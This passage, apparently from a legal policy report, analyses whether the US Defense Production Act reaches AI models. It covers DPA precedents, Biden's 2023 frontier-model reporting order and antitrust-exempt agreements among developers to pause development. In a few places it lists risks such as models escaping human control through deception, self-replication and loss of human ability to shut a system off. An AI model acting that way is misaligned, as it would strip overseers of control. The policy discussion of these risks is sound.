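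Mehra disagrees with the broad reading on whether advanced models or their weights are "critical infrastructure". Some people might say they are because the definition includes cyber-based systems, but Mehra argues that the Act's structure and history point to "supply constraints or tangible needs", and that AI "is not in short supply". This is not a convincing reading of the definition. Scarcity is a condition for some of the Act's powers, but it is not part of the definitions of national defense or critical infrastructure, and Congress can hardly have meant only tangible things when it wrote "cyber-based". A better objection to treating a model as infrastructure is that the country could usually manage without it.

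### Is a model a "material" or a "service"?

Once a purpose is within national defense, the terms that describe what the government can buy, fund or allocate come into play. Congress defined five that matter for AI:

| Term | Meaning in section 702 | Where it matters | Closest AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials | Raw materials, articles, components, products and items of supply, plus technical information and services ancillary to their use | Allocations, Title III | A copy of a model that the buyer runs on its own computers |
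| Services | Any effort needed for, or incidental to, various activities, including national defense programs | Allocations | Access to a model on the developer's computers |
| Facilities | Most buildings and structures, and services relating to their use | Allocations | A data center |
| Industrial resources | Materials, services, processes and manufacturing equipment needed for an efficient and modern defense industrial base | Title III | A model that arms manufacturers use to design parts |
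| Critical technology item | Materials that employ, derive from or use a technology the President has designated as essential to national defense | Title III | A model, if the President has designated AI |

The priorities authority in section 101(a)(1) applies to "contracts or orders", so it does not depend on any of these terms. If the Navy orders access to a model, the statute does not require anyone to decide whether the Navy has bought a material or a service. That question arises mainly because the 2012 executive order divides this authority among departments by type of resource.

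Access to a model fits the term "services" well. Most customers use a frontier model by sending requests over the internet to the developer's computers, which return answers, and they never receive a copy of the model. Running those computers is an "effort", and the definition covers it almost automatically if a national defense program needs it.

The statute less clearly covers model weights. The definition of materials begins with minerals and metals, and a skeptic could argue that everything else in it should be tangible too. But "products" is a broad word that people commonly use for software, and the definition "includes" the listed things without excluding others. A model that a company sells or licenses for customers to run themselves is probably a product. The word fits less naturally for weights that a company has never offered to anyone. Such weights don't easily count as "technical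 information" either, because that phrase covers information that helps someone use a material, such as a manual, and weights are the thing being used.

Whether a model is a product or a service can affect its developer's protection under the Act. The scarcity test in section 101(b), which limits government control of general distribution, applies to "any material in the civilian market" and does not mention services. If a model is a product, its developer could invoke that limit. If the developer only sells access, the government could argue that the limit does not apply, which would give a cloud service less protection than physical goods such as masks. Congress probably did not intend this, and a developer could reply that materials include ancillary services. But access to the model is the main thing the developer sells, so "ancillary" describes it poorly.

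A material becomes a critical technology item only if the President designates the technology behind it as "essential to the national defense". If the President designated AI, a model that counted as a material would qualify, and the company that developed it might be able to get loans or purchase commitments under Title III. The designation would not let the government order the company to do anything, and it would not settle whether model weights are materials.

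### Three systems, step by step

A consumer chatbot that helps people write letters and plan meals is outside the Act's definition of "national defense." It has no part in a military program. If it went down for a week, many people would be annoyed and some businesses would lose money, but they could use another chatbot or do the work themselves, so its loss would not debilitate national security. It doesn't protect infrastructure or, unless it has other abilities, threaten any. Selling access to it is a service in the everyday sense, but the government has no national defense purpose to connect that service to. If the Army bought access for a program to build and supply tanks, that contract could fall within the definition, but the public version would still be outside it.

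Suppose instead that a large regional grid operator uses a model to decide which power plants run and which lines carry the load. The grid is a vital system, and a serious failure could shut down hospitals, factories and military bases. Whether the model is also vital depends on the backup. Losing it might be only an inconvenience if human operators can take over within minutes. But if the model makes thousands of adjustments an hour that nobody could make by hand, even degraded performance might cause a blackout. Degradation is a realistic worry. Department of Energy researchers, cited by ARI, warn that such models can give unpredictable outputs in energy applications unless operators take precautions.

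The government may not need to decide how vital the model is, because repairing a malfunctioning model protects the grid, and that is enough to meet the definition. A copy in the operator's control room would probably count as a material (a product or component), while a remote connection to the developer would be a service. The definition therefore covers the grid model, but only this installation and the work needed to keep it safe. The developer's other customers do not become part of national defense just because one customer runs a grid. A model that helped a small town schedule its streetlights would be a much weaker case, because its failure would have no national effect.

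The hardest case is a model that can find serious flaws in widely used software. Nobody's power or bank account depends on the model continuing to run, so it is not critical infrastructure itself. It can still come within national defense because it can help defenders repair flaws in the software that infrastructure runs on, or help attackers exploit them.

Two government announcements make the example concrete. On 5 December 2026, the FBI warned in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) that attackers had used AI since at least October in campaigns against several critical infrastructure sectors around the world. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.) The attackers were automating several stages of a break-in, from looking for targets to stealing data, and some used a tool called ARTEX. Skinner's *FBI issues new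 warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) reports that CISA said earlier that week it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, including some at infrastructure organizations.

The FBI's warning supports a program to defend the organizations under attack. Because the FBI did not identify the attackers, "homeland security" would be a doubtful basis for the program, but infrastructure protection would work whatever their motive. It does not matter that the FBI described data theft rather than blackouts, because "debilitating" refers to the importance of the system under attack, and protecting a vital system includes protecting it from small attacks. The warning is much weaker support for action against a particular frontier developer because it does not name any company's model as the source of the attacks.

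In the other announcement, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and were not shared by newer "post-quantum" encryption standards. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, took this as a strong sign that no cryptographic catastrophe was imminent, although both companies recommended moving to the new standards faster.

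That reassurance makes drastic measures harder to justify, but it does not remove the subject from the definition. Payment networks and power companies are vital whether or not an attack is close, and "protection" is normally done in advance. If a bank needed new encryption software and the supplier had a long queue of other customers, moving the bank to the front would be infrastructure protection. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, so other organizations may soon compete for the same engineers and products.

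The government could say it needs access to the unreleased models to find other weaknesses before an attacker does, which is a protective purpose. If a company already gave outside testers access, the government could plausibly call that access a service. The weights of a model the company has never offered to anyone are harder to classify. The government would probably have to call them an "article" or a "product", and the company could reply that a file it has never supplied, and does not intend to supply, is neither.

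## How has the government used the wider definition outside AI?

The government uses the Act overwhelmingly for weapons. Its civilian uses are few, but some have little connection to the military. Since 2020, Presidents have invoked the Act for meat, baby formula, battery scrap and coal. In April 2026, President Trump also cited AI's demand for electricity as a reason for using it. Most of these uses fit the parts of the definition that Congress wrote before 2001, such as energy and emergency preparedness, better than the words it added in 2003 and 2009.

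### From a program to a rated order

A department must approve a program before anyone can put a priority rating on an order for it. Russell counted 50 approved programs across the government in March 2025, including weapon systems and the Strategic National Stockpile of medical supplies. The Secretary of Homeland Security approves programs for critical infrastructure and homeland security, but has delegated the running of the priorities authority to the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), the department's disaster agency.

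Suppose an office in Homeland Security wants to replace sabotaged control equipment at a group of water plants. Guidance from FEMA sets out the steps:

1. An authorized official checks that the project fits an approved program. If it doesn't, the official can ask FEMA to approve a new one.
2. The official checks that the contract is eligible for a rating and picks a symbol for the type of program. The symbol for protecting or restoring critical infrastructure is N7.
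3. The contracting officer writes "DO-N7" into the contract, adds delivery quantities and dates and a statement that the supplier must follow the priority rules, and signs it.
4. The supplier must normally accept the order if it sells that kind of equipment and can meet the dates, and it passes the rating down to its own suppliers.

None of this requires the President to declare an emergency. An agency can rate an order even when the supplier is willing to fill it, since FEMA compares a rating to an insurance policy against delay. But Homeland Security cannot rate orders for energy, health resources or civil transportation on its own authority and has to ask the department in charge of each.

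Russell's figures for fiscal years 2018 to 2024 show how rarely the government uses this process for anything but weapons:

| Department | Priority ratings |
|---|---|
| Defense | About 2.1 million |
| Energy | 412,204 |
| Homeland Security | 1,536 |
| Health and Human Services | 82 |
| Commerce | 13 |
| Agriculture and Transportation | None reported |

All but four of the Department of Energy's ratings came from the agency responsible for nuclear weapons. That leaves at most about 1,635 non-military ratings, or fewer than one in 1,500 of all ratings. Homeland Security issued only about 800 ratings in seven years that were not for disaster recovery, so at most that many of its ratings went to infrastructure protection.

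### Software and IT services

The Department of Defense rates all its procurement contracts, including those for software and computer services, but Russell's totals do not separate these from contracts for aircraft parts. The clearest civilian examples are still the FBI and airport security programs that Bhatia described to the Senate in 2003.

The Department of Homeland Security works under tighter limits, which would affect an order for AI. According to FEMA, the department may not rate items meant mainly for administrative work, such as managing staff or money. It may rate a product that is commonly available on the commercial market only if the product needs major modifications, the department can't get enough of it in time, or the purchase is for emergency work under Title VI of the Stafford Act.

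Homeland Security normally couldn't put a rating on an order for an ordinary AI subscription to help defend water networks unless the developer was short of capacity. That limit wouldn't apply if it wanted the same subscription to prepare for hurricanes, so here the 1994 wording gives officials more freedom than the 2003 wording. But the limit comes from the Department of Commerce's delegation of authority to Homeland Security, not the Act, so Commerce could relax it.

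### Ventilators, masks and vaccines

The COVID-19 pandemic was the biggest civilian test of the Act. The government could justify its medical purchases as emergency preparedness or stockpiling, both of which were in the definition before 2001.

On 27 March 2020 Trump told the Department of Health and Human Services to make General Motors accept orders for ventilators. The company did not normally sell ventilators, which is usually a reason to refuse a rated order, but it was already preparing to build them with Ventec, a small manufacturer. In April the department gave General Motors a rated contract worth about $489 million for 30,000 ventilators. The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, had argued that the Act could not create supplies that didn't exist.

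The Chamber had a point. Russell reports that at one stage, more than ten companies with priority ratings were trying to buy the same scarce fabric for masks and ventilators. A rating doesn't help much when every competing buyer has one. Officials from several departments had to start meeting to discuss how their ratings would affect suppliers.

The only allocation order of those years was more intrusive. An allocation can require a company to reserve goods for rated orders, divert them to a new purpose or limit how much of them goes to a particular use. In April 2020 the Department of Health and Human Services used the order to make two American companies sell the department their imported face masks, to prevent hoarding and exports. FEMA officials told Russell's office that the government had previously used allocation orders only for raw materials, never for finished products, and they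 called the episode an anomaly. That same month the manufacturer 3M objected to a separate request that it stop exporting respirators to Canada and Latin America, warning of the humanitarian consequences.

Both the Trump and Biden administrations also gave priority to vaccine-related contracts, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, which monitors federal spending. This drew objections from abroad, including from Adar Poonawalla, head of the Serum Institute of India, a huge vaccine manufacturer. In April 2021 he publicly asked Biden to let more raw materials leave the United States.

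Under Title III, the Department of Defense spent about $730 million on companies that were in financial trouble because of the pandemic, about three times the $234 million that it and the Department of Health and Human Services spent on health resources. The government counts the $730 million as "COVID-19 response," but keeping defense suppliers in business is a traditional use of the Act.

### Meat plants and infant formula

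Trump's order on meat plants is the best-known use of the critical infrastructure part of the definition. In April 2020, COVID-19 was spreading among slaughterhouse workers, and several large plants had closed. In Executive Order 13917, Trump wrote that the closures were "undermining critical infrastructure", found that meat and poultry met the Act's scarcity test, and told the Secretary of Agriculture to take action to keep the plants running.

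Unions objected that the order put workers in danger. A House subcommittee later found that meat companies had lobbied for it and that one of them, Tyson, had drafted a version. Mehra's legal objection, that people could eat other food, is also strong.

The meat order had much less legal effect than its reputation suggests. The Department of Agriculture reported no priority ratings between 2018 and 2024, and the government's only allocation order in that period was for medical supplies. The meat order mainly gave companies an argument against local health officials who wanted plants closed. The President called meat processing critical infrastructure, but the government never compelled a company on that basis.

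In May 2022, President Biden invoked the Act to address a shortage of infant formula. A major producer, Abbott, had shut its plant in Michigan after concerns about bacterial contamination. Biden gave the Secretary of Health and Human Services authority to put formula makers' orders for ingredients ahead of others. The department first let Abbott claim priority for sugar and corn syrup, and let another producer, Reckitt, claim it for filters.

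Using the Act for infant formula is hard to fit within the definition because there was no terrorist attack or natural disaster, and formula has no special military use. The best arguments are probably that a national shortage of food for babies is a public health emergency, and so a matter of emergency preparedness, or that the formula supply is critical infrastructure because losing it would debilitate public health. The second argument is stronger than the one for meat because many babies have no substitute for formula. Analysts at the Cato Institute objected on policy grounds, blaming the shortage largely on tariffs and import rules that kept foreign formula out.

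### Minerals

Minerals are easier to connect with defense, since weapons contain them, but the government has defined them very broadly. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump Administration's Invocation of the Defense Production Act for Mineral Production* (2025) describes an order Trump signed in March 2025 to increase American mineral production. The order covers critical minerals, uranium, copper, gold, potash (which farmers use as fertilizer) and any other "element, compound or material" that the chair of a White House energy council chooses to add. Military production is the natural basis for the order, at least for minerals that weapons makers use.

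The order let the Department of Defense and the US International Development Finance Corporation, an agency that mainly invests in poorer countries, use the Act's financial powers for mining. Trump also waived the requirements for a separate written determination and for congressional approval of spending above $50 million on a shortfall. He justified the waivers by citing the national energy emergency he had declared that January, although they also covered spending on gold and potash.

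The Congressional Research Service was concerned that the Development Finance Corporation had been slow to make loans under the Act during the pandemic, and that its inspector general had warned that domestic work could distract it from its main job. Another concern was that the order told agencies to stop asking mining companies for certain disclosures when they applied for money. The Service suggested that Congress could limit which agencies a President may give these powers to.

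In July 2026 Trump went beyond subsidies and applied the Title I scarcity test to recoverable minerals, such as shredded batteries, old magnets and metal shavings. The White House's *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 101 of the Defense Production Act* (2026) also let the Secretary of Commerce add more materials. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says the purpose was to restrict exports, and cites military production and US dependence on imports.

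This is one of the few recent cases in which a President has used the Act to stop companies selling something. The President acted because the United States wanted more of the material for itself, not because anyone thought old batteries were too dangerous to sell. The case therefore offers little support for restricting a product because of what its buyers might do with it.

### The 2026 energy determinations

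The definition lists energy production separately, so Presidents don't need to call it critical infrastructure or homeland security, though they sometimes do. In the White House's *Memorandum on Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303* (2022), Biden justified support for makers of electrical transformers partly by the "preservation of domestic critical infrastructure" and partly by the needs of a clean energy economy. His administration also spent $250 million under the Act on factories for electric heat pumps.

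On 20 April 2026 Trump signed five determinations. According to *New Defense Production Act Presidential Determinations Authorize Department of Energy Action*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, they cover coal and baseload power (plants that run around the clock), large-scale energy infrastructure, the electric grid, petroleum, and natural gas. All five rely on the energy emergency declared in January 2025.

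In the White House's coal determination, *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303 of the Defense Production Act* (2026), Trump wrote that without enough coal power the country would lack the stable electricity to support military installations, industrial growth and "the high-energy demands of emerging technologies, such as artificial intelligence". He found that coal mines, railways, barges, export terminals, stockpiles and work to extend the life of power plants were essential to the national defense, and directed the Secretary of Energy to spend money on them.

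The determination mentions AI only in its explanation, not among the things Trump found essential, and it places no duty on any AI company. Trump didn't need to mention AI, because the definition already covers power generation. The determination shows that his administration regards powering AI as part of the case for national defense spending, but not that AI models themselves are within the definition.

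The other determinations are at least as relevant to data centers, which need transformers and transmission lines. But the White House determination on the grid does not mention AI or data centers. Trump based it on an aging network, slow production and dependence on imported equipment. The determination on large-scale energy infrastructure, which FAS calls an apparent catch-all, does not mention them either, but it is broad enough to help almost any power project that serves a data center.

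That determination also stretches the Act's categories. Trump found that site preparation, permitting and financing instruments were "industrial resources, materials, and critical technology items", although a permit is not a material in any ordinary sense and is certainly not a technology. If those categories can include a permit, they can easily include a file of model weights. But the more loosely a President uses the statute's words, the weaker his usage is as evidence of what they mean.

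News reports linked the grid determination to AI more than its text does. In E&E News' *Trump invokes war powers to juice fossil energy, grid*, an unnamed energy industry official said the administration was using the war with Iran to address worries about reliability and about electricity prices, which were rising as companies built data centers. Transport Topics' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act for Energy Projects* listed AI-driven demand, fuel costs and the midterm elections among the pressures behind the five determinations.

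The money came from $1 billion that Republicans in Congress had set aside for the Act in July 2025. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) lists what the Department of Energy has promised from it:

- up to $425 million to upgrade 13 coal-fired power plants
- up to $75 million for a coal export terminal in Oakland, California
- up to $50 million for transmission lines in Virginia and West Virginia
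- $42 million for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York

The Oakland terminal fits the AI rationale badly, because exported coal does not power American data centers. For the pipeline, the department relied on the natural gas determination, in which Trump called gas capacity "critical infrastructure". New York officials opposed the project. Roll Call noted that the administration had announced several of these investments in places with competitive elections that November.

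The grid spending filled a gap in an ordinary program. Boudreau (2026) reported in *DOE turns to defense funds to squeeze more from power grid* that the department was turning to the Act as a Biden-era grant ran out. The department probably used the Act because it could still find funds there, since the same kind of work is unlikely to have become a matter of national defense only when the other money was gone.

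On 22 October Trump issued another determination on petroleum, this time to the Secretary of War rather than the Secretary of Energy, who had received the April one. It covers oil exploration, production, refining, pipelines and marine terminals, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026), and names no projects. Reuters' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* (2026) attributed the rise in crude and diesel prices to the war with Iran and Ukrainian attacks on Russian refineries. This is a more traditional justification than cheaper electricity, since armed forces need fuel in a war.

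### The critics

Grabow calls the Act a "general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention". That description fits how two administrations with nearly opposite energy policies have used it, Biden's to fund heat pumps and Trump's to fund a coal terminal.

Taxpayers for Common Sense is concerned about the cost. Congress provided $952 million for Title III in the ten fiscal years to 2019 and at least $4.4 billion in the next six, nearly eight times as much per year. The group connects this growth with the wider definition and with what it calls an "increasingly broad range of perceived national defense needs". The wider definition was probably only part of the cause, since Congress last changed it in 2009 and the spending began to rise sharply in 2020. The definition let Presidents spend on new purposes, but the pandemic and the war in Ukraine did more to prompt Congress to provide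 the money.

Environmental law professor Dan Farber (2026) remarks in *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?* that the Act seems to contemplate "fairly heavy-handed economic control" and that a truly socialist president would do well to read it carefully. The Act's opening findings favor renewable energy, but FAS expects Trump's determinations to exclude wind and solar power. A later President could reverse that choice without amending the Act.

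### How far these uses count as precedent for AI

A President who wanted to apply the Act to an AI company could cite all of these episodes. Long and consistent practice is some evidence of what a law means, particularly if Congress knows about it and keeps renewing the law. But Presidents have an interest in reading their own powers broadly, and a reading can be wrong even if they have relied on it many times.

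Most of the recent uses gave companies money. A coal plant owner who receives a grant has no reason to argue that coal isn't national defense, so a doubtful reading of the term can go unchallenged for years. S&P Global reported that analysts and trade groups thought the April determinations could still be challenged. An AI company that received an unwelcome order would have strong reason to object, and the government would then have to defend its reading.

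Congress has shown some acceptance of the energy and pandemic uses by funding them. It provided $1 billion for the Act in the main pandemic relief law of 2020 and $500 million in the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, as Taxpayers for Common Sense notes. The 2025 money is weaker evidence, because the law states no purpose for it beyond carrying out the Act. Supporters of that funding had fossil fuel projects in mind but left them out of the text to comply with budget rules. Congress did not address forcing companies to act in any of these appropriations.

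The most useful precedent for AI is Homeland Security's standing category for programs that protect or restore critical infrastructure. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that runs the priorities system, also lists critical infrastructure among the needs the system serves in its *Defense Priorities and Allocations System Program (DPAS)*. If Homeland Security ordered AI software to repair a damaged power network, officials could use the N7 symbol and the usual forms without needing a new theory of national defense. They would still have to show that the software met the limits on commercial products.

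## Can the Act be used to oversee AI as a danger?

The federal government has used the Act to oversee AI as a danger only once, and only to collect information. From January 2024, the Department of Commerce required companies to report on their most powerful models. President Trump ended the program a year later, before any court had ruled on it. The Act supports such reporting requirements fairly well. It could also let AI companies agree to slow down together if a President wanted them to, but it is a poor basis for a government licensing system.

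### The reporting order of October 2023

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). In section 4.2, he told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing or intending to develop "dual-use foundation models", and from anyone who acquired or owned a very large computing cluster.

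Biden's order defined a dual-use foundation model as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its three examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and escaping human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against misuse.

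Those abilities are hard to predict before training, which is presumably why Biden used computing power as a stand-in. Until Commerce set its own criteria, the reporting duty applied to:

- any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros)
- any model trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, with more than 10^23 operations
- any cluster in a single data center with very fast internal connections and a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second

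A cluster of exactly that size, running at full theoretical speed, would reach the main training threshold in about eleven and a half days.

Developers had to describe their training plans, say who held the model's weights, and explain how they protected the training process and the weights from attackers. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, which look for a system's flaws and dangerous abilities, and the developers' response to those results. Until the government issued guidance on testing, this meant any tests a company had already run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, self-replication and the use of tools to influence real or virtual events. Cluster owners had to report the location and computing power of their machines. None of these duties required a company to get permission before training or releasing a model.

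Commerce sent developers a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. That September, its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make the reporting permanent. A company would have notified the bureau every quarter of any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including those it planned for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. A company that gave up such work would have had to confirm this for seven more quarters before it could stop reporting.

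The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds and that the paperwork would take them a combined 5,000 hours a year. The main threshold was higher than the computing power behind "all or virtually all models in use" at the time. The program was therefore aimed at a handful of rich companies, and mostly at models they had not yet released.

The rule was still only a proposal in November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in an archive of AI laws and policies. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* reports that Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. This removed the instruction to create the rule.

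### Why section 705 needs only a loose link to national defense

Biden did not name a section of the Act, but Commerce relied on section 705, whose link to national defense can be much looser than Title I's. Under Title I, an official who puts a priority rating on an order has to point to a contract that serves a national defense program. Section 705, titled *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* in the U.S. Code, lets the President demand information whenever he considers it "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to enforce or administer the Act.

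A survey can therefore come before any program or contract, because its purpose may be to find out whether the government needs one. The sentence Congress added in 2003 on industry studies backs this reading, because it lets the government ask almost any industry how well it could support the national defense. An AI company can't avoid a survey by showing that its model isn't critical infrastructure or that it has never sold anything to the Pentagon.

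The duty to answer is enforceable. If a company ignores a subpoena, the government can ask a federal court to order compliance, and the court can punish further refusal as contempt. Willful refusal is also a crime, with the same maximum penalties as refusing a rated order. The $10,000 maximum fine is trivial for a frontier developer, so the threat of contempt or prison matters more. An official who willfully leaks a company's confidential answers faces the same criminal penalties.

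The bureau's proposed rule connected frontier models to national defense mainly by treating their developers as suppliers. Makers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers already used AI to improve accuracy and maneuverability. Makers of satellites and radar used it to separate signals from noise, and cybersecurity companies used it to detect attacks faster. The bureau argued that these manufacturers would need the most capable models to stay competitive, so the government had to know who was building them and whether to encourage more. The bureau said the government also had to know whether the models were reliable enough for work in which an accident could kill someone, and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them.

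Any careful customer would ask these questions. The bureau's last reason was closer to oversight. Foreign adversaries or other hostile groups might use the models to develop weapons, so the government wanted to know what dangerous abilities the developers had found. Yet the bureau tied even this reason to industry, saying the answers would help it decide whether to invest in countermeasures and whether safeguards against theft and misuse were adequate.

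The bureau made little use of the words Congress added after 2001. Section 4.2 of Biden's order mentioned the protection of critical infrastructure, although elsewhere the order defined "critical infrastructure" by the PATRIOT Act rather than the Defense Production Act. But when the bureau quoted the definition of "national defense", it quoted only the first sentence, which includes homeland security but not critical infrastructure protection. Its main argument would have worked almost as well under the 1992 definition. The episode is good evidence that officials saw AI companies as part of the industrial base, but it provides hardly any evidence on whether "protection" of infrastructure covers restraining those companies.

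### The objections to Biden's order

Republican politicians, libertarian commentators and some technology lobbying groups questioned whether the order was lawful. The Mercatus Center noted that Biden was relying on a Cold War law in an order driven by worries about broad "societal harms". In its 2024 memo on existing legal powers over AI, LawAI collected the main objections and thought most of them were weak.

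The best-known objection was that the Act is about "production… not restriction". LawAI called this "legally dubious", and it is dubious as an objection to section 4.2 of Biden's executive order, which did not restrict anything. Section 705 of the Act lets the President obtain information, and Congress did not limit that power to information about how to increase production.

A more careful version of the objection has some force, though. The President may demand information only to administer the Act. If the Act gives no power to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, a survey whose real purpose is to decide which models to stop does not help administer it. The bureau avoided this problem by linking its questions to investment and to the reliability of military products. That link is convincing for questions about cybersecurity but weaker for tests of whether a model can copy itself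 to other computers, which are more relevant to the risk of losing control of AI than to buying military equipment.

Critics also said that AI did not present a "national emergency". LawAI thought this argument dubious too, and the statute supports LawAI's view, since neither section 705 nor the definition of national defense requires an emergency. In other parts of section 4.2, Biden told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models. For those rules he used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which does require a declared emergency, and he cited the one President Obama had declared in 2015 over cyberattacks.

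Some history supports the critics. LawAI quotes President George H. W. Bush, who said when Congress renewed the Act in 1992 that collecting such data from companies in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately into the lives of Americans". His remark has no legal force, and a later law weakens it. In 2003 his son, President George W. Bush, signed a law in which Congress expressly authorized industry studies without confining them to wartime.

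LawAI was more troubled by the lack of an end date. The bureau's earlier surveys were one-time studies, such as its study of information and communications technology supply chains, completed in February 2022. Biden wanted reports on an "ongoing basis". The statute can accommodate that, since it lets the President issue regulations and require companies to keep records, powers that suit continuing reports better than a single questionnaire. But the sentence on industry studies more naturally authorizes a study that ends. This was probably the program's weakest legal point, although the bureau could have avoided the problem by sending a new survey every year.

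Nobody had sued over the program when LawAI wrote its memo. The program shows that Commerce could collect this information with powers it already had, and that companies would not necessarily fight it. It doesn't show that a judge would have agreed with Commerce, since companies may have answered because a confidential survey was cheaper than a lawsuit. Trump's revocation of the order didn't settle the question either, because a President can drop a lawful program for policy reasons. As long as the Act remains in force, Commerce could send AI companies another survey without a new order from the President.

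A demand to test the models themselves would be a bigger step. Section 705 covers inspection of a person's "premises or property", and a model is its developer's property, so the government could argue that the section covers testing. Lawfare wrote that the President would be "hard pressed to find a clear hook" for compulsory vetting of a model that had little direct connection to a specific defense effort or to the industrial base. That doubt is strongest where the government wants to decide whether a company may release the model, because Section 705 contains no power to act on what an inspector finds.

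### Agreements to slow down

Under section 708, the companies would restrain themselves. A developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to one that doesn't, so several developers might be willing to slow down only if the others did too. Antitrust law may prevent them from agreeing to do so. Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that an agreement to pause development could look like a restriction on output, a classic violation of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute.

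The companies' legal risk depends on what they promise each other. An article in Lawfare describes a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it and tells the other developers. They then pause work on similar models until someone has investigated and reduced the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, it runs little legal risk because there is no agreement. A firmer commitment would make the scheme more dependable but would also increase the risk.

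Companies have reason to take the risk seriously. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that a September 2026 lawsuit accused the four developers of coordinating to slow AI development, which may have harmed their paying subscribers.

LawAI suggested section 708 as a way around the problem. Under a government-sponsored agreement, companies could share information about dangerous capabilities, do safety research together, adopt common standards, or agree to pause or pace the growth of their training runs. LawAI thought this could become an effective "voluntary pseudo-licensing regime" without any new law.

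The legal protection would be broad. Under section 708, companies can use the defense against private lawsuits and claims under state antitrust law, as well as against federal prosecutors. Getting it takes several steps:

1. The President finds that conditions "may pose a direct threat" to the national defense or to the programs that prepare for it.
2. The official who will run the process consults the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission at least ten days before approaching companies, and gets the Attorney General's approval to do so.
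3. The companies draft the agreement at meetings that the official chairs, under published rules, with a week's public notice and a verbatim transcript.
4. The official certifies that the agreement is necessary, and the Attorney General finds in writing that nothing less anticompetitive would reasonably achieve the purpose.
5. The government supervises the agreement, can end it at any time, and must renew it after five years if it is to continue.

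Trump's munitions memorandum of June 2026 shows how little the first step requires. In the Federal Register (2026) text, he repeated the statutory test and gave one sentence of reasons, citing limited capacity, fragile supply chains and long waits for parts. He gave no figures, named no company and did not claim that an attack was near. Because the test uses the word "may", the threat only has to be possible. The finding was also not a response to a sudden crisis. Cadenazzi, the Pentagon official in charge, said he had been pushing for the arrangement for nine months, Roque reported.

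A finding about AI could be just as short. A President might write that models able to automate attacks on power and payment networks could reach the public before operators can fix their software, and that this may directly threaten the protection of critical infrastructure. This finding would rest directly on the words Congress added in 2003.

The agreement would not have to increase production either. Until 2009, section 708 agreements had to provide for defense through preparedness programs and the expansion of supply "beyond levels needed to meet essential civilian demand". An agreement to build less could hardly have met that test. Congress then replaced the whole phrase with "national defense", according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Voluntary agreements and plans of action for preparedness programs*. This change is one of the better answers to the claim that the Act is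 only about production, but it isn't a complete one, because the section's heading still refers to expanding production capacity and supply, and the government's recent uses have that aim. Besides munitions, these uses include a Department of Energy consortium to secure the supply of nuclear fuel, described in an April notice in the Federal Register (2026).

The Attorney General's finding would be harder to get than the President's. For an open-ended pause, the Attorney General would have to conclude that sharing test results or a shorter delay would not be enough. The finding is more likely for a narrower agreement. In an example from Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, several companies would like to give the government more than 30 days to examine a model before release, but each fears falling behind if it does so alone. An agreement among them to allow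 90 days would have a clear protective purpose and a definite end, and government testers would be involved anyway.

Even a good agreement would bind only the companies that joined it. The participants must be reasonably representative of the industry, but the government can't use section 708 to force a developer to sign. The procedure is also slow for research in which, as Just Security stresses, people may need to warn a competitor at short notice. A faster procedure skips the advance consultation with the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission, but it is available only after something has damaged critical infrastructure, such as a successful AI attack on the power grid, so it wouldn't help prevent such an attack.

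### What people proposed in 2026

LawAI made its suggestion in 2024. Two detailed proposals from 2026, one from Felstead and one from Just Security, would protect the same kinds of cooperation, including pauses, but neither mentions section 708.

Felstead considered changing the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which reduces the antitrust risk of joint research. That law doesn't cover agreements to restrict output, so Congress would have to add an exception for delays that reduce a demonstrated risk. Felstead also suggested an exemption modeled on the one Congress passed in 2015 for sharing information about cyberattacks, or new guidelines from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission. The agencies had withdrawn their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024.

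In July 2026 two senators and two representatives, split evenly between the parties, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. It lists six kinds of AI risk, including help with making weapons, serious risks to critical infrastructure, and a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee or switch off an AI system. Companies could share information about these risks and coordinate delays in developing or releasing models. The bill would leave far more to the companies than section 708 does:

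| | Section 708 | The July 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the process | The President or a delegate | The companies |
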